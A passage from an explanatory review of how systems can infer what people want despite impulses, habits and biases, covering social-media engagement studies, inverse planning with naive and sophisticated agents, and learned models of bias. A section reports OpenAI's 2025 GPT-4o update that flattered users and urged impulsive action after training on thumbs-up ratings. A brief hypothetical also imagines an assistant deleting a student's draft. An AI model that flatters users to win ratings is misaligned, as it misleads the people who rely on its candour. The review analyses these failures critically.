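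The number of options on the screen also matters. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of tempting her impulsive self, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will tempt it. But more options also give her long-run self something better to choose from. In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues computed, the number of options that maximised engagement tended to be higher than the number best for the user, though they found an exception. An AI agent that offers someone a shortlist of lunches faces the same trade-off.

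### What a platform could measure instead

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the two kinds of long session apart. The simplest is to ask people how satisfied they were. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so a platform could not use them to rank every post, but it could use them to check whether changes that increase engagement also increase satisfaction. It could also compare satisfaction across sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish.

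A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the third row of the table, the user wanted to watch five items but watched nine, and the four extra items show how moreish the content is. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regretted time, because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

Users' behaviour gives some evidence of how moreish content is. In the model, the long-run self decides whether to open the app, so a platform should count its visitors as well as the minutes they spend. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become more moreish. The platform could also insert breaks into the feed, because people who are there only on impulse are more likely to leave at a break than people who are still interested. Autoplay removes breaks, so if it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing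 of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

These tests rely on the designer's beliefs about how a break or autoplay affects people, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge "cannot be inferred from data alone". The model also shows only that engagement and utility can diverge. Finding out how far they diverge requires comparing what people do with a separate measure of what they want.

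### How much social media use is unwanted?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, used people's willingness to restrict themselves as that measure. They recruited about 2,000 American adults who agreed to install an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on apps that participants found especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

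A randomly chosen group could use the app to set their own daily limits. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit once they reached it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks of the experiment. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

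These limits are good evidence of time inconsistency because the same person sets the limit in advance and reaches it later. People whose choices were merely noisy would have little reason to pay for a way to stop themselves.

Allcott and colleagues also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after they ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that social media is habit-forming, meaning that using it now makes people want it more later.

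Both groups reported that they were less likely to use their phones for longer than they intended. The group that received payments also scored higher on an index of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

The best-known number from the study is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief, rounds this to about one-third. The 48 minutes is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits saved because it comes from a model in which using an app less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. The model's assumptions include linear demand and habits that fade at a constant rate. The 22 minutes was measured directly, but the experiment had its own problems. Participants had responded to advertisements on Facebook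 and Instagram, the experiment began early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting their limits. Allcott and colleagues expect the feature would have had less effect without that guidance.

The study shows that a system would overestimate how much people value these apps if it treated every minute of use as a minute they wanted. Assuming they wanted none of those minutes would be worse, since by the model's estimate about two-thirds of the use would remain if people had perfect self-control. The study does not show that ranking algorithms cause the overuse. People also overuse web browsers, which mostly have no feed to rank. To sell advertising, companies may have made their apps more tempting, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from the temptation of having a phone within reach.

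The results are also relevant to Kleinberg and colleagues' suggestion that platforms count their visitors. Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by only about 4%, so people seem to forecast their sessions fairly well, as the model assumes. But if opening the app is itself a habit, the number of visitors could stay high long after people stopped wanting to visit.

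### Do people want the tweets they engage with?

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that the ranking algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Because they had chosen the accounts in the second set, the comparison separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of those choices.

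The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, users liked the tweets the algorithm selected slightly more than the most recent tweets, but they liked its political tweets less than the most recent political ones. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, and more of them attacked the other side.

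Twitter nevertheless found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their tweets. In an independent experiment, also in 2023, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks and found a similar effect on engagement, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). For political tweets, revealed and stated preferences therefore conflict.

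One explanation is that angry tweets capture users' attention even though, on reflection, users would rather not see them. Another is that users may enjoy political fights more than they will admit in a survey. Twitter's commercial aims could explain why it chose to maximise engagement, but not why users engaged with tweets they said they did not want. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating about 20 tweets in a row may have tired participants.

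Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. From each person's 20 or so tweets, they selected the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, so what people say they want to read can be quite one-sided. Milli and colleagues caution that they had very few tweets to choose from, half of which the algorithm had selected for engagement. With a larger pool, people might have picked civil tweets from their opponents.

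### Are considered choices less biased?

People scroll quickly and with little thought. If that is the main source of their errors, an algorithm that learns from slower choices should inherit fewer of them. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this by studying prejudice, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions.

In their first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a stranger's name that signalled race and gender. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so they revealed nothing about the films. Some participants had five minutes to choose and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone from their own group, compared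 with 1.4 points for the unhurried participants.

Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same new set of people. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked recommendations from a person's own group 2.7 places higher than other recommendations. The gap was about one place for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

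A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. The rushed men favoured their own group by 0.5 percentage points and the unhurried men by 0.8, the reverse of the prediction. Neither figure differed significantly from zero. But the algorithms did show the predicted pattern, favouring the participant's own group by 3.3 places after training on rushed choices and by 1.9 after training on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm averages over many similar choices and can therefore reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. That may be right, but a ranking can also turn a tiny difference in predicted clicks into a difference of several places, so the algorithms may have magnified patterns that arose by chance.

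Agan and colleagues also examined two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people mostly scroll past without much thought. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users report that they consider these choices more carefully. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see posts from their feeds. Among posts that users wanted equally, News Feed ranked those from friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. The study found no detectable difference among friend suggestions. An audit of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, had similar results, though its estimate for friend suggestions was less precise.

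Facebook runs both algorithms and sells advertising whichever feature people use, so commercial aims alone do not easily explain why one algorithm favoured people's own group and the other did not. But the algorithms differ in more than how carefully people choose, and the ratings differed too. Agan and colleagues asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar they were with each suggested friend. The laboratory experiments are therefore better evidence about the effect of speed than the audits, which are more useful for showing that News Feed departs from what its users say they want.

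In a smaller group of 104 users, reactions differed more from users' stated wishes than the feed did. Friends of the user's own race wrote 45% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 60% of the ten posts users had most recently reacted to or commented on. If Facebook learns from those reactions, the feed could become more biased over time.

Agan and colleagues propose a correction that needs only a small survey. A platform would ask some users how much they want to see various posts, estimate how far clicks depart from these ratings for each type of post, and adjust everyone's rankings accordingly. This would reduce the racial bias in News Feed if the ratings are sound. But it might increase political bias, because the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study favoured their own side even when they had time to think. Milli and colleagues suggest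 that political loyalty is partly a considered preference. A slow choice is therefore useful evidence of what someone wants, but it could still be a mistake.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

Developers of chat assistants rely heavily on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model on people's comparisons or ratings of its outputs. A rating is a stated preference, but it can have the same trouble as a click, because a user can press a thumbs-up button within a second of reading an answer, before she has acted on the advice or found out whether it was any good.

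On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete.

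During training, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the model is adjusted to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably increased the flattery, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

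A small change in weights can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Suppose the main signal gives the candid answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings carry 40% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.78. At 50%, the flattering answer does, by 0.80 to 0.75. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own. Several changes that each look harmless could together have the same effect, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened.

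OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release. The update did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. In an A/B test, which compares how different users respond to two versions of a product, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

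The episode fits the idea that people enjoy agreement in the moment but do not want an assistant that always agrees with them, though it does not prove this. The users who liked the update in testing and those who complained after its release may have been different people, each with consistent preferences. OpenAI also changed several things at once, and says that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

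Commercial aims may have contributed too. OpenAI's A/B tests measure how much people use the product and how they rate it, and any company has reason to release a version its customers seem to like. The only detailed account of the decision comes from OpenAI. OpenAI did not say in either statement how much higher users rated flattering answers, or whether those answers changed anyone's decisions, so the episode is much better evidence about how ratings can distort training than about how flattery affects people's judgement.

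Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky and doubts that people understand all the ways it can go wrong, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI still considers the data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for flattery before each release, and block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

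OpenAI needs a standard other than user ratings to block a release that users like. It uses its Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and discourages flattery. A lunch agent would also need such a standard to disregard a thumbs-up for the fried chicken, and the office worker might reasonably want to know who wrote the standard.

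## How can a system infer preferences and biases together?

In the example of the man who buys doughnuts, the system that modelled his temptation chose every lunch correctly, but only because it had been given the strength of that temptation, 3 points. A real system would have to estimate that number from the same lunches it uses to infer what he likes. Evans and colleagues proposed estimating preferences and biases together, using a model of a person who plans ahead but discounts hyperbolically and may have false beliefs.

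### Two people go out for lunch

How someone with hyperbolic discounting plans also depends on what she expects herself to do later. Economists distinguish between naive and sophisticated agents, meaning people here rather than software. A naive agent wrongly expects that she will value the options later as she does now. A sophisticated agent foresees her later choices, including those she would now like to prevent, and plans around them. For example, on Sunday a naive office worker resolves to eat salad all week and expects to do it. A sophisticated one expects that she would otherwise give in by Tuesday, so she pays for five salads in advance.

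Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice and Beth, who have similar preferences and live in a small neighbourhood drawn on a grid. The neighbourhood has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The shortest route to the café passes one of the doughnut branches. Alice takes that route but goes into the doughnut shop when she reaches it. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop and eats at the café.

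Alice's walk is hard to explain if she is consistent. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she would have gone to the first branch, which was closer. If she had wanted the café, she would have kept walking.

### The formula

The model keeps the softmax rule but replaces utility with expected utility, which includes everything the person expects to happen after she acts:

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

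Here *s* is her situation, *a* is an action she could take in it, and *d* is how many steps away that action is. The first term is the utility of the action itself, discounted for the delay. The second is the expected utility of whatever follows, where *s′* is the next situation and *a′* is what she expects to do in it. Each step therefore depends on the next, and the calculation continues until she has eaten.

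The two types of agent differ only in how they predict *a′*. Write *C*(*s*, *d*) for the choice she would make in situation *s* if she evaluated it from *d* steps away:

| Agent | Expected next action | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | *a′* ~ *C*(*s′*, *d* + 1) | She will choose then as she would choose for herself now |
| Sophisticated | *a′* ~ *C*(*s′*, 0) | She will choose then as she really will when she gets there |

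When either the naive or the sophisticated agent acts, *d* is 0, so only the sophisticated agent predicts her own behaviour correctly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that naive, sophisticated and optimal behaviour would be the same if people discounted exponentially.

Some invented numbers show how this produces the two walks. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant one utility on arrival and another a step later, so that a meal can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards. Suppose a doughnut is worth 8 on arrival and −4 a step later, while the café is worth nothing on arrival and 16 a step later. The first doughnut shop is two steps away and the second is three. The café is five steps away by the short route and seven by the detour. Walking costs nothing and *k* is 1. At the start, the two agents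 expect the following:

| Route | Naive agent expects | Sophisticated agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, past the second doughnut shop | Café, worth 2.29 | Doughnut, worth 1.20 |
| Detour | Café, worth 1.78 | Café, worth 1.78 |
| First doughnut shop | Doughnut, worth 1.67 | Doughnut, worth 1.67 |

Alice, who is naive, takes the short route. When she reaches the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 8 − 4/2 = 6 to her, and the café two steps further on is worth only 16/4 = 4, so she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows she would do the same, so she takes the detour. If the detour were closed, she would go straight to the first doughnut shop, since she would end up with a doughnut either way and would rather have it sooner. She would take the short route only if she valued the café at more than 24, because then she would walk past the doughnuts.

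### False beliefs

So far Alice and Beth know which restaurants are open. To drop this assumption, Evans and colleagues replace the known situation with a probability distribution *p*(*s*), which describes how likely the person thinks each possible state of the world is. When she observes something, *o*, she updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule:

$$p(s \mid o) \propto p(s)\,p(o \mid s)$$

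She then averages expected utility over the situations she thinks possible, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. Suppose noodles are worth 20 to her and she is 90% sure that the noodle shop is open. Before discounting, she plans as though going there were worth 18, even if the shop closed down last week. Once she sees that it is closed, her probability that it is open falls to zero and she makes a new plan.

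### Running the model backwards

A program that observes a walk has to infer five things about the walker: her utilities *U*, her initial beliefs *p*(*s*), her discount rate *k*, her noise parameter α, and her type *Y*, which is naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all. Evans and colleagues call a full set of these θ. For each θ, the program calculates how likely that person would be to take the observed path, then multiplies this by how plausible θ was beforehand:

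$$P(\theta \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The result is a posterior distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs and biases. Evans and colleagues began by treating all values within a limited range as equally likely. They then divided each range into a grid and had the program check every combination. Ten values for each of five parameters (three utilities, the discount rate and the noise parameter) and three types of agent would give 300,000 combinations, not counting beliefs. The program has to plan a walk for each one, which is feasible in a neighbourhood with four places to eat.

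Evans and colleagues wrote the agents in WebPPL, a programming language that carries out this kind of inference automatically. To add another bias, someone could therefore change only the few lines that describe how the person plans.

#### Alice's path

From Alice's path, the program infers that she is either naive or very noisy. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. With the numbers above and no noise, the café must be worth between 11.7 and 24 to her.

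Noise could explain Alice's path whatever her preferences, but it would make that exact path unlikely. If she picked one of three directions at random at each of four steps, the chance of her taking it would be 1 in 81. If she were naive, she would take it every time, provided her utility for the café fell in the right range. If the program initially assigned equal probability to every value from 0 to 40, the chance of the utility falling in that range would be 31%, so her path would be about 25 times as likely if she were naive as if she were choosing at random. In a full comparison the ratio is smaller, because the doughnut utilities and the discount rate must also take suitable values, and because her choices could be only partly random.

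#### Beth's path

Beth's detour links how much she values the café to how steeply she discounts. If the café is worth little to her, she has no reason to walk so far to reach it. If it is worth a great deal, she could have taken the short route without giving in. Evans and colleagues found that the program explained her path best when the two were in balance. The same invented numbers, with no noise, show what this means:

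| Discount rate *k* | Café utilities that would produce the detour |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | None |
| 0.5 | 12.0 to 13.3 |
| 1 | 15.0 to 24.0 |
| 2 | 17.5 to 46.7 |

The program therefore cannot infer from a single walk that Beth values the café at 20. It can narrow down the combinations, and more walks may or may not narrow them to one.

#### The closed noodle shop

If the noodle shop is closed, Beth's path can also be explained without temptation. She may have wanted noodles, walked to the shop, found it closed and continued to the café. If she strongly believed the shop was open, her path is most likely if she also values noodles highly. If she knew it was closed, her path is equally likely however much she likes noodles, so it provides no information about her taste for them.

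If Beth was avoiding doughnuts, an assistant should keep offering her routes that avoid them. If she was misinformed, it should tell her the noodle shop's opening hours and send her the short way to the café, which would be bad advice for someone avoiding temptation. Her next walk might show which explanation is right, because she now knows the noodle shop is closed. If she was misinformed, she would probably take the short route, and if she was avoiding temptation, she would probably take the detour again.

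#### Two doughnuts and one café

Evans and colleagues also gave the program three walks by the same person, who ate at a doughnut shop on two of them and took Beth's detour to the café on the other. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise, which also makes its predictions of what she will do next uncertain. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that she prefers the café.

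The detour outweighs the two doughnuts because someone who simply likes doughnuts would have no reason to take it. But a probability of 0.59 means odds of only about 1.4 to 1. Evans and colleagues also found that the probability of a café preference rose above 0.59 when the program started by assuming that high noise was less likely. The result is good evidence that the method can rank two meals in the opposite order to how often the person chose them, but an assistant that acted on odds of 1.4 to 1 would often be wrong.

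### Would people draw the same conclusions?

Alice and Beth are fictional, so Evans and colleagues checked the program's inferences by asking people to interpret the same walks. They assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had already seen her make two trips that suggested she liked the café. They then rated the plausibility of several explanations from 1 to 3. The top-rated explanations were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it, ahead of others such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. The explanations came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own, so the researchers did not introduce the idea of temptation themselves. But they had ruled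 out false beliefs and shown participants evidence that the walker liked the café, which made temptation the natural explanation.

In the second experiment, participants saw one walk, without the earlier trips or the assurance that the walker was well informed, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's, which now passed a closed noodle shop. Some wrote that Alice had not known about the closer doughnut shop, or that she preferred the other branch. Others thought Beth had been looking for noodles. Evans and colleagues matched the common explanations to four properties in the model. For both paths, the people and the program ranked the same three properties as most plausible, though this is a fairly easy test to pass with only four to rank.

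Both also rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences as more plausible than time inconsistency. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of utilities that temptation requires, such as 11.7 to 24 for Alice. A lunch agent that has seen only one order should therefore usually check for an ordinary explanation, such as an out-of-date menu, before concluding that its user has weak willpower.

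In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks with two doughnut lunches and said which place the walker preferred. Of these, 54% (±7) chose the café, and Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 0.59. The interval runs from 47% to 61%, so the result is compatible with people being evenly split. The interval may also be too narrow, since the usual formula for a 95% interval gives about ±14 if each person gave one yes-or-no answer.

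The two figures also measure different things, since 0.59 is the program's confidence that she preferred the café and 54% is the share of people who chose it. If everyone had been 59% confident that she preferred the café, all 50 would have chosen it. The experiment suggests that people do not simply count meals, because then most should have picked doughnuts. It is weaker evidence that they reason as the model does.

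Agreement with human judges is an indirect test. A program that matched them perfectly would also share their mistakes. For example, people may well assume that a stranger who walks past a vegetarian café "really" wants vegetables. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority, along with trying the method in more realistic settings.

### Other kinds of mistake

Such a model could also include biases other than time inconsistency. In their slides, Evans and colleagues describe John, a hiker who chooses between a spectacular tall peak with a small risk of disaster and a safer short one. If John weighs the risk correctly and still climbs the tall peak, he must value the view highly. But he may judge the climb by imagining a few ways it could go. If he imagines ten and the risk is 1%, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes a disaster. He might then climb the tall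 peak even if he would not think the view worth the risk. A program that allows for this would treat his climb as weaker evidence that he values the view enough to risk his life.

Researchers have since built more detailed models of particular limits and tested them mostly on simulated people, whose preferences and biases they can set in advance. They can then check the program's answers against the truth, which was impossible with Alice and Beth, but the simulated people behave exactly as the theory predicts.

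#### Impulse and deliberation

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, divides the decision-maker into a fast, impulsive system and a slow, deliberate one, much as Kleinberg and colleagues divided the social media user. Each system has its own utility function. The deliberate system makes the final choice, but overriding an impulse takes effort, and the effort is greater when the impulse is stronger:

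$$V(a) = r_2(a) - \psi\,\big(r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\big)$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the utilities of the impulsive and deliberate systems, *a*\* is the action that the impulsive system ranks highest, and ψ is the cost of self-control. Peysakhovich's example is a dieter who can have a doughnut or a kale smoothie. The impulsive system assigns 1 to the doughnut and 0 to the kale, while the deliberate system assigns −1 to the doughnut and 1 to the kale. Choosing the doughnut takes no self-control, so its overall value is −1. The kale has an overall value of 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses it if ψ is no more than 2.

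Self-control is easier when the dieter chooses in advance, because the impulsive system discounts the future more steeply than the deliberate one. In Peysakhovich's simulations, the impulsive system keeps 60% of a reward's value for each step of delay, and the deliberate system keeps 99%. At those rates, the dieter would choose kale for tomorrow if ψ were at most 3.3, and for the day after if ψ were at most 5.4. The simulations set ψ to 5, so the dieter would have a doughnut today, plan another for tomorrow and choose kale for the day after. The model therefore produces reversals much like those of hyperbolic discounting.

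Peysakhovich then placed simulated dieters on a grid with a doughnut and a kale smoothie. Those who started far enough away walked around the doughnut to reach the smoothie, while those who started next to the doughnut ate it. In a naive version of the simulation, the impulsive system acts as if every later step will follow its impulses, so each step past the doughnut takes effort and the dieter keeps well away from it. In a sophisticated version, the impulsive system takes later self-control into account, and the dieter passes one square away from the doughnut.

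From 50 walks for each possible starting square, he tried to recover the dieters' preferences with three models, one of which assumed that the dieters were rational:

| Model used for inference | Sophisticated dieters | Naive dieters |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sophisticated two-system | Right | Right order of preference |
| Naive two-system | Wrong | Right |

The rational model inferred that the dieters liked doughnuts because it could not otherwise explain why those who started near doughnuts ate them. An assistant relying on that model would offer a dieter a doughnut rather than nothing, although the dieter's deliberate system would prefer nothing. The naive two-system model, which allows for impulses, led to the same mistake when the dieters were sophisticated, even though its only wrong assumption was about what one part of the mind expected of the other.

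Peysakhovich also gave every model the true discount rates and plenty of nearly noiseless data, because he wanted to show that the rational model fails even under favourable conditions. No human participants were involved. When he fitted the models, methods that improved an estimate step by step often settled on very poor answers, so he used a slower search that compares many candidate solutions.

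Peysakhovich sees the two-system model as an improvement on hyperbolic discounting because it gives a consistent answer to whether a change makes someone better off. With hyperbolic discounting, the answer depends on whether the Sunday self or the noon self counts. The two-system model avoids this because he assumes that the deliberate system's utilities are the person's true ones. The program can estimate both systems' utilities, but it cannot infer from the walks which are the person's true ones.

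#### Imperfect memory

People also make poor choices because they forget. Someone who has lost her phone may search a room she has already checked, which looks irrational to anyone who remembers that she was there. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts sensibly on beliefs that her memory has distorted. She can learn the truth and then forget it, whereas in Evans and colleagues' model a person starts with a false belief and corrects it when she sees the truth.

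Zhu and colleagues used a maze shaped like a T. A simulated user starts in the corridor, looks into a room at the bottom to see which of two objects is there, and then has to go to the end of the T that has the matching object. At every step, each memory of having seen the object has a probability θ of disappearing. (This θ measures forgetfulness only, unlike the θ that stood for a whole person above.) The simulated users learned to cope with their limitations:

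| Chance of losing a memory at each step | What the user does |
|---|---|
| 0% | Looks once and goes to the correct end |
| 40% | Looks for longer to collect several memories |
| 70% | Looks, forgets and goes back to check |
| 100% | Does not look and guesses |

Looking for longer helps because each memory fades separately. At θ = 0.4, a single memory has a 22% chance of surviving three steps. With three memories of the same age, the chance that at least one survives is 52%.

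The program observing these users has to infer both how forgetful they are and what they currently believe. It keeps a set of guesses about θ and, for each guess, a set of possible memories. After every step it updates the memories, works out what a user with those memories would believe and do, and gives more weight to the guesses under which the user's actual move was likely. This method, called nested particle filtering, avoids having to check every possible history of remembering and forgetting, which soon becomes impossible.

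Zhu and colleagues tested it on users with 11 levels of forgetfulness. The average error in the estimate of θ fell by 90% after 45 steps, and after 100 steps it was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with different memories often act alike, so the estimate did not always improve steadily. In one run it shifted between the true value of 0.4 and 0.6 before settling on 0.4.

They then trained an assistant that knew where the goal was and could either remind the user of what she had seen or tell her which way to go, which carried a larger penalty. It mostly didn't intervene when users had good memories. It reminded moderately forgetful users shortly before they had to turn, and gave the most forgetful users directions because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

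All of these users were simulated. The program had the correct map of the maze and the correct description of how memories fade, and had to find only how fast they fade. Zhu and colleagues say that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. The program did not have to infer preferences either, since every user wanted to reach the matching object. If some had preferred the other end of the maze, the problem would have been much harder, because a turn away from the object could have reflected a preference or a lapse of memory.

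#### Limited attention

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to things that people overlook. In its model, a driver pays attention to only some of the objects on the road. She weighs how much each one matters to her plan against the effort of tracking it, but her habits also affect what she notices. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, may habitually ignore ice. An observer who assumes that she has seen the ice could conclude that she does not mind skidding into a parked car.

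Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits on a small grid and estimated each driver's habits from 125 drives. They estimated a habit of ignoring traffic cones, which do little damage, more accurately than a habit of ignoring parked cars, where a collision ends the drive. Parked cars matter so much to the plan that even drivers with this habit tend to notice them, so it rarely affects what they do. The habit may be harmless on those roads but cause an accident on another. The researchers also applied the method to scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, but the drivers whose habits they estimated were still AI systems. As in the maze, the drivers' preferences were fixed in advance.

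#### Preferences and mistakes in language models

Recent work again infers both at once, but from the choices of language models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which what is best for one player conflicts with what is best for the group or the environment. Their method estimates how much a model values its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. It also estimates how steeply the model discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how inclined it is to repeat its choices and how noisy those choices are. Without this second set of estimates, a model that cooperates too little because it fails to look ahead would appear selfish.

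Estimating preferences and mistakes together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did. Estimates from one game also helped to predict behaviour in the others, whereas standard tests that measure such preferences one at a time did not consistently help. The researchers had instructed the models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, so they could compare the estimates with those instructions. The estimates matched the broad priorities, but the exact weights varied with the model and the game.

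The comparison is less direct than in a simulation, since a mismatch could mean that the method made a wrong inference about the model or that the model did not follow its instructions. The second possibility is also a problem for someone who delegates a decision, because an assistant could have an accurate description of what she wants and still choose as though she wanted something slightly different.

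## Can biases be learned from data, and how accurate must the model be?

In most of the models described so far, researchers chose in advance which bias to look for. Evans and colleagues wrote hyperbolic discounting into their program, so it only had to estimate how strong the bias was. A lunch agent that serves thousands of people would encounter biases that nobody had specified, and its estimates of how strong the others were could be wrong.

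### Learning the planner

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, meaning the process, biases included, that turns a person's utility function into behaviour. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She has underestimated how long the work takes, a common error known as the planning fallacy. A program that allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that acted on this inference could delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

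A program that allowed every possible planner could explain any behaviour with any utility function, so Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This was not enough, because someone who wants salad and is good at getting it behaves exactly like someone who hates salad and always fails to avoid it. So they added a second assumption, and tried two versions of it.

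In the first version, the program already knows what the person wanted in some tasks:

1. It trains a neural network on those tasks until the network, given what she wanted, does what she did. The network is now a model of her planner.
2. It keeps the network fixed and searches for the utility functions that would make it reproduce her behaviour in the other tasks.

In the second version, the program knows none of her utility functions but assumes that she is close to optimal:

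1. It simulates a perfectly rational person and trains the network to imitate her.
2. It uses this network to make a first guess at what the real person wanted.
3. It adjusts the network and the guesses together until they fit her behaviour better.

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated people who moved around randomly generated grids, in which seven squares were worth seeking or avoiding. One person planned optimally. The others were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner who saw only nearby squares, and two who misjudged how reliably their moves would work, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each also had a version with softmax noise, which made 12 people. Both algorithms received 8,000 demonstrations per person, and the first also received the utility function behind 7,000 of them.

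The scores below are percentages of the best possible result. They measure how well someone would do by planning perfectly with the inferred utility function:

| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume softmax noise | Learn from known goals | Learn from a near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
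| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

On average, learning the planner beat assuming softmax noise by seven to ten points. But all four methods in the table used a neural network to plan, and the network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed no bias, the score for the optimal person rose to 98.1%. The exact calculation also beat both learning algorithms for every biased person without noise. It scored 96.1% for the naive discounter, even though it was wrong about how he planned. It did badly with most of the noisy people, scoring 8.7% for one who was noisy but otherwise unbiased.

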